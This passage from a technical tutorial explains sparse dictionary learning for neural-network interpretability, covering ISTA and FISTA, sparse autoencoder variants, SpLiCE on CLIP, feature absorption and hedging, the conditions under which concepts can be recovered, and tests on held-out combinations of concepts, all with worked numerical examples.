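A small case shows what step 1 does. Take the atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the state $x = (2.9, 3.2)$, and only non-negative coefficients. Many combinations rebuild $x$ exactly, including $(2.9, 3.2, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 4)$. The second has the smaller sum, 4.5 against 6.1, so a very small penalty selects it. Larger penalties change the answer:

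| $\lambda$ | Coefficients | Reconstruction | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | $(0.4, 0, 3.9)$ | $(2.74, 3.12)$ | 0.18 |
| 1 | $(0, 0, 3.3)$ | $(1.98, 2.64)$ | 1.08 |

We can check these answers because, at the optimum, every atom in use has a dot product of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual, and no unused atom has a larger one. For $\lambda = 1$ the residual is $(0.92, 0.56)$, and its dot products with the three atoms are 0.92, 0.56 and 1. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. Without it, the best coefficient for $d_3$ alone would be 4.3, and the penalty lowers it to 3.3.

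With thousands of atoms, an iterative solver has to find the coefficients. The basic one, ISTA (the Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm), starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats

$$z \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; z + \tfrac{1}{L} D^{\top}(x - Dz) - \tfrac{\lambda}{L}\Big)$$

where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^{\top}D$. Each pass computes the current residual, raises the coefficients of atoms that point along it, subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient, and sets any negative result to zero. (If coefficients may be negative, the subtraction moves each one towards zero instead.) In the example $L = 2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the first pass gives $(0.95, 1.10, 1.65)$, with all three atoms in use, and the second gives $(0.93, 0.99, 1.75)$. As $d_3$ accounts for more of the state, less remains for the other two, and their coefficients fall until they reach zero and the third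 settles at 3.3.

FISTA, the "fast" version that Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum. Each pass starts from a point a little beyond the latest coefficients, in the direction in which they last moved:

$$y = z_t + \beta_t\,(z_t - z_{t-1})$$

The number $\beta_t$ grows from 0 towards 1. After $t$ passes, the gap between the objective and its best value is at most proportional to $1/t^2$, compared with $1/t$ for ISTA.

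### The sparse autoencoder as a shortcut

Solving a separate problem for each of several billion activations is expensive. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the solver with an encoder, a fixed function that computes all the coefficients in one pass:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + Dz$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second formula is the additive model again, with the atoms as concept directions. Gradient descent trains the encoder and the dictionary together, adjusting $W_e$, $b_e$, $D$ and $b$ to minimise the squared residual plus a sparsity penalty.

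O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what this shortcut loses. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best coefficients an SAE's encoder can produce and the best an unrestricted solver could find with the same information. The encoder is called "amortised" because the computation used to train it once is spread over every later input.

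The three atoms above are enough to produce a gap. Suppose each state is a positive multiple of one atom. The encoder's output for $d_3$ must be zero at every positive multiple of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so neither its bias nor either of its weights can be positive. But then the output is also zero at $(0.6, 0.8)$, where it should be 1. The correct coefficient for $d_3$ is the smaller of $x_1/0.6$ and $x_2/0.8$, which one ReLU applied to one weighted sum can't compute.

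O'Neill and colleagues proved more generally that an encoder with one linear layer followed by a simple non-linear function always has a gap when two or more concepts can be present at once and there are fewer dimensions than concepts, but enough for a solver to recover them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability this encoder lacks "explaining away". For example, wet grass is evidence for both rain and a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the grass is just as wet. An iterative solver makes this adjustment through the residual, as it did when $d_3$ displaced the other atoms.

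It is less clear how much the gap matters in real models. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for eight text-classification tasks on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. Average accuracy was 95.8% on coefficients from FISTA with its own learned dictionary, 94.6% on those from an SAE, and 95.6% on the raw activations. The comparison changes the dictionary as well as the solver, so the SAE's lower score may not be due to its encoder. On synthetic data, running FISTA on an SAE's own dictionary made little difference, because many of the atoms pointed in the wrong direction.

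Vafaii and colleagues deliberately changed both parts. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder and corrects for the slow learning of rarely active atoms. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched published SAEs at detecting single concepts after training on about 6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 8 billion for those SAEs. This large reduction in training data again can't be attributed to the solver alone, and Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results for iterative solvers on language models as mixed.

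### Dictionary size and sparsity rules

The user of an SAE chooses how many atoms it has. O'Neill and colleagues used 16,896 for the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, and OpenAI researchers had already trained an SAE with 16 million on activations from GPT-4. A larger dictionary generally leaves a smaller residual, but it doesn't always give better concepts. When Vafaii and colleagues went from about 16,000 to 524,000 atoms, BeFOND kept getting better at detecting and isolating concepts, while the standard SAEs largely stopped improving. In O'Neill and colleagues' SAE, 11% of the atoms were never active, even though training periodically reset inactive atoms to new random directions. Other SAEs add a third term to the objective to keep every atom in use.

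Researchers usually report sparsity as $L_0$, the average number of active atoms per state, which was about 36 in that GPT-2 SAE. Allowing more active atoms shrinks the residual but makes each state harder to interpret.

The main SAE variants differ in how they turn the encoder's raw scores into sparse coefficients:

- **ReLU** SAEs use the penalty on absolute values, so they shrink the coefficients they keep, as in the worked example.
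- **TopK** SAEs keep the $k$ largest scores and set the rest to zero. They need no penalty, but every state gets the same number of atoms, however simple or complex it is.
- **BatchTopK** SAEs keep the largest scores across a whole batch of states, so $k$ is only an average and a complex state can use more atoms than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.
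- **JumpReLU** SAEs learn a threshold for each atom. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged.

To illustrate the rules, suppose the encoder's weights equal the atoms of the worked example, with no bias unless stated. The raw scores for $(2.9, 3.2)$ are then 2.9, 3.2 and 4.3, its dot products with the three atoms.

| Rule | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| ReLU, with a bias of −3 | $(0, 0.2, 1.3)$ |
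| TopK, $k = 1$ | $(0, 0, 4.3)$ |
| BatchTopK, $k = 1$, in a batch with the weaker state $(0.3, 0.1)$ | $(0, 3.2, 4.3)$ |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 3 | $(0, 3.2, 4.3)$ |

TopK happens to give the best possible answer with one atom. BatchTopK and JumpReLU also keep $d_2$, and since $d_2$ and $d_3$ overlap, the sum counts their shared part twice and overshoots to $(2.58, 6.64)$. The solver's second choice was $d_1$, even though $d_2$ has the higher score. A trained encoder would have different weights, so the table does not rank the variants. It does show why a high score doesn't prove that an atom belongs in the sum.

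Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective and can use any of these rules. The first few atoms must rebuild the state by themselves, as must a larger group containing them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimizes the sum of the groups' losses. This encourages the early atoms to stand for common, general concepts, since a small group has too few atoms to give each detail its own.

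### SpLiCE: a dictionary made of words

Sometimes a suitable dictionary already exists and only the coefficients need to be found. CLIP models are trained to place matching images and texts close together in a shared space, so the embedding of the word "dog" can serve as an atom for pictures of dogs. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this idea. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes both SpLiCE and DN-CBM, a method that learns its dictionary instead.

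Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, so they subtracted the average image embedding from the images and the average word embedding from the words, then rescaled everything to length 1. For an image $x$ and a matrix $C$ of word embeddings, SpLiCE solves

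$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - x\|^2 + 2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

and adds the image average back to the result. Bhalla and colleagues allowed only non-negative coefficients because most concepts have no meaningful opposite. "Day" minus something might be "night", but it is hard to say what minus "tiger" would be. When they did allow negative coefficients, the reconstructions came slightly closer to the originals, but the selected words matched human captions less well.

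The main experiments used 5 to 20 words per image, and the words were often revealing. For example, pictures of monarch butterflies had high coefficients for "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the test images for that class did contain purple flowers.

To measure task accuracy, Bhalla and colleagues used zero-shot classification, which assigns an image to the class whose name has the closest text embedding. These are their results with 20 to 35 words per image:

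| Dataset | Original CLIP embedding | SpLiCE reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 (objects) | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

The reconstructions were poor, and their cosine similarity with the original embeddings was often no higher than with a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic information in the embeddings, such as lighting or camera angle, which a sum of words leaves out. High zero-shot accuracy can't confirm this explanation, though it may be right. Zero-shot classification depends only on the part of an image embedding that lies along the text embeddings of the class names, and SpLiCE builds its reconstruction from text embeddings. The rest of the vector could hold meaningful concepts that this test doesn't measure.

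Another of their experiments suggests that vocabulary isn't the whole problem, since CLIP is only approximately additive even when the parts are known exactly. They placed two images in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two originals' embeddings. Even with the best weights, the cosine between the rebuilt and actual embeddings averaged about 0.76, which leaves roughly 40% of the squared length in the residual.

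A fixed dictionary also can't represent concepts missing from its vocabulary. Many classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary. Editing works fairly well when the vocabulary contains the concept. Setting the coefficients for glasses to zero in photographs of celebrities reduced the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, but reduced the accuracy for gender only from 97% to 96%.

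### How atoms go wrong

The objective used to learn a dictionary rewards small residuals and small coefficients but includes no term for concepts, so the learned atoms need not match the concepts a person would list.

**Feature splitting** divides one concept among several narrower atoms, usually when the dictionary is large. If colour and shape in Smith's example from the introduction contribute perpendicular vectors of length 1, rebuilding a red triangle from "red" and "triangle" takes coefficients that sum to 2. A single "red triangle" atom needs a coefficient of only 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with one atom per coloured shape, which leaves "red" without its own atom.

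*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for SAEs trained on DINOv2, an image model that produces a vector for each small patch of a picture. Neighbouring patches of the same region often activated different atoms, and an atom that stood for an object was inactive on some patches inside it. An ordinary SAE's objective treats each patch separately, so shuffling a picture's patches would not change its value. Adding a term that rewards agreement between neighbours produced atoms that matched whole objects and regions better but captured less fine detail.

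In **feature absorption**, a general atom is inactive for some of the cases it should cover. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of an atom that seems to stand for US cities but is inactive for New York and Detroit, which have their own atoms. Suppose "US city" contributes $(1, 0)$ to a state and "Detroit" adds $(0, 1)$. Two correct atoms rebuild Detroit's state, $(1, 1)$, with coefficients that sum to 2. If the second atom turns to $(0.71, 0.71)$, it absorbs the "US city" part and rebuilds the state alone with a coefficient of only 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the residual doesn't reveal the absorption, but anyone who uses the first atom to find US cities will miss Detroit.

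**Feature hedging** mixes correlated concepts into one atom when the dictionary is too small to give each concept its own. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with a single-atom SAE and two concepts, the second of which occurred only with the first. In one version, the first concept occurs alone in 30% of states and with the second in 10%. If the concepts contribute $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and we leave out the bias and the penalty, an atom for the first concept alone leaves an average squared residual of 0.10. The best atom, $(0.96, 0.29)$, lowers this to 0.07 by including some of the second concept. When two concepts tend not to occur together, the atom instead includes a negative amount of the second. The difference of means for French had the same fault when it included half of the formal contribution, but here there are no labels to correct it.

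To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new atoms to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old atom contains part of a concept that now gets its own atom, the old atom should shift along the new one's direction. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 atoms. The shift exceeded the level expected from noise at every size and was largest in the small SAEs, especially those with 4,096 atoms or fewer.

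No dictionary size avoids all three problems, because absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their small inner groups need general atoms that work everywhere. But those groups are small dictionaries, so hedging occurs in them. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance between absorption and hedging by changing the weight on each group's loss, though both problems remained.

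### How atoms get their names

Unlike SpLiCE's atoms, which come with names, the atoms of an SAE are only numbered. There are too many for people to inspect one by one, so researchers have language models name them. O'Neill and colleagues used a procedure that was already standard in 2024. For each of 500 atoms, they collected the ten tokens that activated it most strongly, along with the words that the atom's direction makes the model more or less likely to produce. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short explanation from this material. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the atom, from a set that included at least five that did and five that did not.

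The score was F1, which combines the share of "active" predictions that are correct with the share of active examples found. The median was about 0.6 for the SAE's atoms and 0.83 for atoms from a similar network with a more complex encoder. An F1 of 0.6 is weak, since answering "active" every time would score 0.67 on equal numbers of active and inactive examples.

Even a high score would show only that the name helps predict when the atom is active on examples like those tested. O'Neill and colleagues note that explanations based on the strongest activations can miss what an atom does at lower levels. Absorption can also go undetected, because "US cities" would predict most of that atom's activity correctly and a handful of test examples is unlikely to include Detroit.

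An atom's name can also be misleading in additive reconstruction, because it describes when the encoder activates the atom, not what the atom's direction adds to the sum. In the absorption example, a namer would call the second atom "Detroit" because it is active only for Detroit, but adding it to a state also adds "US city".

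## Checking that the concepts can be recovered at all

A dictionary can rebuild a state perfectly without determining which concepts the state contains, and better training doesn't always fix this. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the geometry of the concept directions determines whether only one set of coefficients or many can produce the same state. Some limits on recovery can be worked out before fitting a dictionary.

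### Many sets of coefficients for one vector

Take again the atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the state $x = (2.9, 3.2)$. Since $d_3 = 0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2$, we can put in any amount $t$ of $d_3$ and take out matching amounts of the other two:

$$x = (2.9 - 0.6t)\,d_1 + (3.2 - 0.8t)\,d_2 + t\,d_3$$

The sum is the same for every $t$. For example, the coefficients $(2.9, 3.2, 0)$, $(1.7, 1.6, 2)$ and $(0.5, 0, 4)$ all give $x$ exactly. Even if we require the coefficients to be nonnegative, $t$ can be anything from 0 to 4, so the state is equally consistent with none of the third concept and with four units of it. More precise measurement wouldn't help, because we already know $x$ exactly.

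With $m$ atoms in $d$ dimensions, there are at least $m - d$ independent ways to change the coefficients without changing the state. For a million concepts in a state of 4,096 numbers, that is at least 995,904 ways.

### How sparsity can restore a single answer

Now suppose we know that only one atom is present. The state $(2.4, 3.2)$ must then be 4 times $d_3$, because the other two atoms point in different directions. If two atoms may be present, sparsity is not enough to determine the coefficients. For example, the coefficients $(2.9, 3.2, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 4)$ each use two atoms and give the same state.

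Subtracting one answer from the other gives the general rule. If $z$ and $z'$ each use at most $k$ atoms and $Dz = Dz'$, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and the difference uses at most $2k$ atoms. Every $k$-atom answer is therefore unique if no set of $2k$ atoms is linearly dependent. The dictionary's spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent, so the condition is $\text{spark}(D) > 2k$. Our three atoms have a spark of 3, which allows $k = 1$ but not $k = 2$. Any $d + 1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are dependent, so this guarantee covers at most $d/2$ active concepts.

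Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that the spark is usually intractable to compute. Mutual coherence is much easier, since it needs only pairs. For atoms of length 1, it is the largest overlap between any two:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

If $\mu(2k - 1) < 1$, no $2k$ atoms can cancel. Each of the other $2k - 1$ atoms can offset at most a fraction $\mu$ of the atom with the largest coefficient, which is too little in total. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the weaker condition $\mu(k - 1) < 1$, but this is not enough. Our example has coherence 0.8, so it meets the weaker condition for $k = 2$, but the answer is not unique.

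The coherence test is pessimistic because it uses the largest overlap between any two directions as the overlap for every pair. A tail bound that Garg and colleagues use implies that a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence below 0.13 with 99% probability. At a coherence of 0.13, the test guarantees a unique answer only when at most four concepts are active.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole sets of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property at order $s$, with constant $\delta_s$, if

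$$(1 - \delta_s)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta_s)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero coefficients. In words, adding up a few atoms roughly preserves the length of the list of coefficients. If this holds at order $2k$ with $\delta_{2k} < 1$, no difference between two $k$-atom answers can vanish. The left-hand inequality also limits the effect of noise. In our example the worst pair is $d_2$ and $d_3$, with $\delta_2 = 0.8$, so two one-atom states that lie 0.1 apart can have coefficients up to 0.22 apart.

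Random dictionaries very probably have the property once $d$ is a large enough multiple of $k \log(m/k)$. But a trained dictionary isn't random, and according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whether SAEs learn dictionaries whose coefficients are unique is poorly understood.

### How many dimensions recovery needs

Compressed sensing studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the measurements are the coordinates of the encoded state. A classical result in the field is that, with suitable directions, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover any $k$ active concepts out of $m$ exactly. The method picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the state. This method is non-linear, and linear readouts need more dimensions.

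The reason is interference. If concept $j$ writes the vector $a_j$ and the probe for concept $i$ is $b_i$, the probe returns

$$\hat{z}_i = \sum_j z_j \,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

Each active concept other than $i$ adds an error. In the worst case all the errors have the same sign, so keeping their total below $\varepsilon$ requires each overlap to be below about $\varepsilon/k$. Fitting $m$ directions with overlaps below $\mu$ takes on the order of $\log(m)/\mu^2$ dimensions, and setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives $k^2 \log(m)/\varepsilon^2$.

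Garg and colleagues proved that choosing the probes more cleverly saves very little. With too few dimensions, some probe must respond noticeably to at least $2k$ other concepts. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign, so an input with exactly those concepts produces a large error. Their lower bound is of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't change the order of growth, so the same limit applies to the one-pass encoder of a ReLU SAE.

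Barin-Pacela and colleagues put numbers into the two formulas for a million concepts with 100 active at once:

| Recovery | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | $k \ln(m/k) = 100 \times 9.21$ | about 920 |
| Linear | $(k^2/\ln k)\,\ln(m/k) = (10{,}000/4.61) \times 9.21$ | about 20,000 |

A typical language-model state has 4,096 dimensions, comfortably more than the first figure and far fewer than the second. But both formulas omit a constant factor whose value is unknown, and the calculation sets it to one. If the constant for non-linear recovery were 5, 4,096 dimensions would be too few for non-linear recovery as well.

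The figure of 20,000 is uncertain for another reason. Garg and colleagues proved their lower bound only for errors above $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$. Here that threshold is 2.24, which is larger than any coefficient, since coefficients lie between −1 and 1. For an error of 0.5, the proof covers at most 36 active concepts, where the formula gives about 3,700 dimensions, just under the typical width. They also state a version for yes-or-no concepts with a looser condition, but its proof relies on a step that doesn't hold at these values. The difference in growth rates is well supported for small $k$, but the claim that 4,096 dimensions are far too few for linear readout of 100 concepts needs other evidence.

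Concept directions also don't have to be nearly orthogonal to be readable. Garg and colleagues constructed a case in which the concept directions are almost parallel to one another, and so are the probes, but every concept is still linearly readable. They added one shared vector to every concept direction and a different shared vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every probe. Reading a concept depends on its probe being nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' directions. The concept directions themselves must be nearly orthogonal only when the probes and concept directions all have length close to 1.

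### Typical inputs and worst cases

The bounds above require a single set of probes to work for every possible combination of $k$ concepts, and relaxing that requirement can greatly change the answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two rarely active concepts that share a single dimension, where one pushes the state up and the other pushes it down. A ReLU readout fails only when both are present, so it recovers each of them almost perfectly on average, with $R^2$ approaching 1 as the concepts become rarer. The best linear readout has an $R^2$ of 1/2. A ReLU helps a lot here but hardly at all in the theorem of Garg and colleagues, because rare collisions have little effect on average error but still count in a worst-case bound. Shi and colleagues point out that bounds which seem to conflict often assume different readouts, concept distributions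 or permitted errors.

For linear readouts, Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, replaced the worst case with a probability. Fix which $k$ concepts are active, then draw all the concept directions at random, and read each concept with its own direction. Interference terms now differ in sign and largely cancel, so their total grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. Without noise, every one of the $m$ readings is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

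$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

This formula has no unknown constant. For 100 active concepts out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, it gives $800 \times 19.1$, or about 15,300 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions it covers 26 active concepts.

A direct estimate suggests that 4,096 dimensions are too few for 100 concepts in practice, which the formula alone can't show because it gives only a sufficient number. If all 100 have coefficient 1, the interference on an absent concept is roughly normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{100/4096} = 0.16$. About 0.07% of absent concepts will then have readings above 0.5, which gives nearly 700 false positives, compared with 100 concepts that are present.

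Under Vompa's result, doubling the number of active concepts doubles the dimensions needed, instead of roughly quadrupling them as in the worst-case bound. A 4,096-dimensional state is still too small for the guarantee to cover the example. The guarantee also assumes that directions are random and unrelated to which concepts occur together, which Vompa acknowledges may not hold in trained models. "Christmas" and "December", for example, may well have similar directions, which would help a readout when the two occur together but make it less accurate when they don't, as with Christmas in July.

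### Whether the dictionary itself is unique

So far we have assumed that the true directions are known. In practice one has to learn them from the states, which raises a separate question of uniqueness. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Dz = (DM)(M^{-1}z)$$

so a different dictionary with different coefficients gives exactly the same states. Sparsity again helps, because mixing up the coefficients usually destroys it. Reordering the atoms, or lengthening an atom and shrinking its coefficient, always remains possible, but neither changes which directions are in the dictionary.

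Barin-Pacela and colleagues summarise the classical condition for recovery as data that are sufficiently sparse and diverse. Diversity makes it possible to isolate an atom's direction. States made from atoms 1 and 2 in varying amounts fill out a plane, and states made from atoms 1 and 3 fill out another. If there are enough dimensions, the two planes meet only in a line, which is the direction of atom 1. If atom 1 appears only with atom 2, there is no second plane and no way to separate the two atoms.

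The concepts must also vary in strength. In Smith's example, one atom per coloured shape was enough only because every red triangle had the same state. If redness and triangularity varied independently in strength, red triangles would fill part of a plane, and scaling a single "red triangle" atom could produce only the states along one line in that plane.

### The theory of atomic features

The classical results compare dictionaries of the same size. An SAE's user doesn't know the right size, so it would be useful to know what happens when size can vary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, addressed this. They assumed that every state is an exact sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ "atomic" directions with non-negative coefficients, that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs in freely varying amounts, and that every dictionary under comparison satisfies the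 lower half of the restricted isometry property. They then proved three things about any dictionary that rebuilds all the states exactly:

- It needs at least $K$ atoms for some states. They call this maximum number its description length.
- If it has exactly $M$ atoms and description length $K$, it is the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of the atoms.
- If it has fewer than $M$ atoms, its description length is at least $2K$.

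A further theorem shows that, for almost every choice of directions, using a smaller dictionary lengthens some descriptions even more. In 4,096 dimensions, removing a tenth of the atoms from a dictionary of one million means that some states need at least 411 atoms, even if 100 were originally enough. These results don't rule out a larger dictionary with longer descriptions.

The assumption about combinations is very strong, because no dataset could contain all of the roughly $10^{442}$ ways to choose 100 concepts from a million. A second result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, is closer to practice. It covers dictionaries that are too small and rebuild the states only approximately, on data in which one atom's presence never guarantees another's. Let $m$ now be the size of such a dictionary. If it uses the right $K$ and its error is within a constant factor of the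 smallest possible, it recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all atoms outside the $m$ most common. These atoms can be a small share of the dictionary. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number guaranteed to be recovered grows only as $\sqrt{m}$.

Peng and colleagues imagine a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. To describe a tree by itself, this person needs a second word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is now as large as if it contained "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a lone tree takes two words instead of one. Using as few words as possible therefore favours the real atoms over invented combinations.

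If the recovery principle holds, directions from a small SAE should reappear in larger ones, and SAEs trained on different data should share directions. We can test both predictions without knowing the true atoms. Peng and colleagues did so on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts and SAEs of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

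| SAE size | Matched in every larger SAE: Gemini | Nemotron | Matched in a retrained SAE of the same size: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

These shares are high for a method with a reputation for instability, and more common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. But at 32,768 atoms (last column), changing only the random seed replaced nearly half the directions.

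Training on different data gave similar results. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal component analysis. Principal components are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they can rotate a long way when two directions have similar variance. The matches are also loose, since two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and about half of each one's squared length lies outside the other's direction. That may be close enough to recognise a concept, but it is a large error when directions are added up to rebuild a state.

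The theory also predicts that a sufficiently large SAE recovers both general concepts and their special cases, whereas Chanin and colleagues found that absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues expect absorption to get worse and then better as atoms are added. With one atom for pets, an SAE learns a general pet direction. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no atom is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Peng and colleagues saw this pattern for words beginning with "a". An SAE with 2,048 atoms had a general "a" atom that was active for only 24% of words beginning with "ab", compared with 95% for the corresponding atom in the largest SAE. But the dip in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active atoms as the largest ones, so it may have been caused by a $k$ that was too small.

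Even in this theory, nested concepts don't have unique directions. Suppose again that "US city" contributes $(1, 0)$ and "Detroit" adds $(0, 1)$, so that Detroit's state is $(1, 1)$. We can also write that state as $2(1, 0) + (-1, 1)$. Since Detroit is always a US city, both versions have the "US city" and "Detroit" atoms active on the same inputs, with no negative coefficients. The data can show when the "Detroit" atom should be active, but not whether its direction is $(0, 1)$ or $(-1, 1)$.

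### What a practitioner can check

The easiest check is to compute the coherence $\mu$ of the fitted dictionary. If $\mu(2k - 1) < 1$, where $k$ is the largest number of active atoms, the coefficients are unique for that dictionary. Most large dictionaries will fail this test, but their coefficients may still be unique. A more informative check is to take sets of atoms that are active together, add their closest neighbours, and compute the smallest singular value of each set. A value near zero means that those atoms can nearly cancel, so the coefficients can be badly wrong even when the residual is small. There are far too many sets to try them all, so this check can find a weakness but can't show that a dictionary has none.

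One can also test recovery directly by making up sparse coefficients, adding the atoms in those amounts, and checking whether the solver or encoder returns the same coefficients. The made-up coefficients should resemble the real ones in number and size. An encoder that fails this test on its own dictionary will not do better on real states. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran this test on synthetic data with the true dictionary, and the iterative solver FISTA recovered the coefficients almost perfectly at every size they tried.

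If the data is labeled, a table of which concepts occur together shows which directions we can separate. When two concepts always appear together in fixed proportion, we can recover only their joint direction. When one concept never appears without the other, the direction of the narrower concept is ambiguous, as it was for Detroit. Collecting inputs that break the pattern can fix this, but sometimes no such inputs exist, as with Detroit, which is always in the United States.

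More data would not settle some other questions. The guarantees depend on the true number of concepts and the number active at once, and both are unknown. These checks apply to the fitted dictionary, which may be well-conditioned and still differ from the one the model uses. Every theorem here also assumes that the state is a sparse sum. Finding that many directions persist across SAEs is evidence for that assumption, but strong clusters in the data might produce some of the same persistence even if the state is not a sparse sum.

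## Rebuilding embeddings for unseen combinations of concepts

If concept directions really add, they should also give the state of a combination that was missing from the data, such as a blue triangle when nobody has encoded one. A good score on the states used in the fit is weak evidence of this. Suppose a model encodes four coloured shapes in three dimensions:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
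| Red | $(3, 1, 1)$ | $(3, -1, -1)$ |
| Blue | $(-3, 1, -1)$ | $(-3, -1, 1)$ |

The first coordinate depends only on colour and the second only on shape. The third depends on the combination, since it is 1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two. The mean of the four states is zero, so averaging the states that share a value gives $(3, 0, 0)$ for red and $(0, 1, 0)$ for square. Their sum rebuilds the red square as $(3, 1, 0)$, with a residual of length 1, and the same is true of the residuals for the other three states. The squared residuals total 4 and the squared lengths of the states total 44, so $R^2$ is $1 - 4/44$, or 0.91. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3 and lowers $R^2$ to $1 - 4/12$, or 0.67.

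Now leave out the red square and fit the directions to the other three states. If colour and shape add, the red square must be the red circle plus the blue square minus the blue circle:

$$(3, -1, -1) + (-3, 1, -1) - (-3, -1, 1) = (3, 1, -3)$$

The true state is $(3, 1, 1)$, so the squared error is 16, whereas a guess of zero would have had a squared error of 11. The state nearest to the prediction is the red circle, so the sum also gets the shape wrong. This error was not visible in the fit, because a constant, a colour difference and a shape difference can rebuild any three of these states exactly.

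The third coordinate is an interaction, a part of the state that depends on the combination of values rather than on each value separately. Averaging over the complete grid leaves the interaction in the residual. When the red square is missing, the interactions of the other three states distort the fitted directions, and the errors in those directions add up in the prediction.

For a complete grid, ordinary least-squares theory gives the size of this effect. If the grid has $N$ combinations and the fit has $p$ free vectors, leaving out one combination multiplies its residual by

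$$\frac{1}{1 - p/N}$$

The constant counts as one free vector, and a concept with $n$ values adds $n - 1$. The coloured shapes have $p = 3$ and $N = 4$, so the residual grows from 1 to 4. For four concepts with ten values each, $p = 37$ and $N = 10{,}000$, so the residual grows by only 0.4%.

To test whether red and square add on a large grid, we therefore have to leave out every input that is both. Suppose each coloured shape comes in ten sizes, and size adds a fixed vector. If we leave out one red square, the other nine stay in the fit, and the residual of the one we left out grows only to 1.43. Leaving out all ten brings it back to 4.

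### A protocol for held-out combinations

1. Choose the combinations to leave out, and remove every input that has one of them.
2. Fit the directions to the remaining inputs by least squares.
3. Predict each held-out embedding by adding the directions for its concept values, plus the constant.
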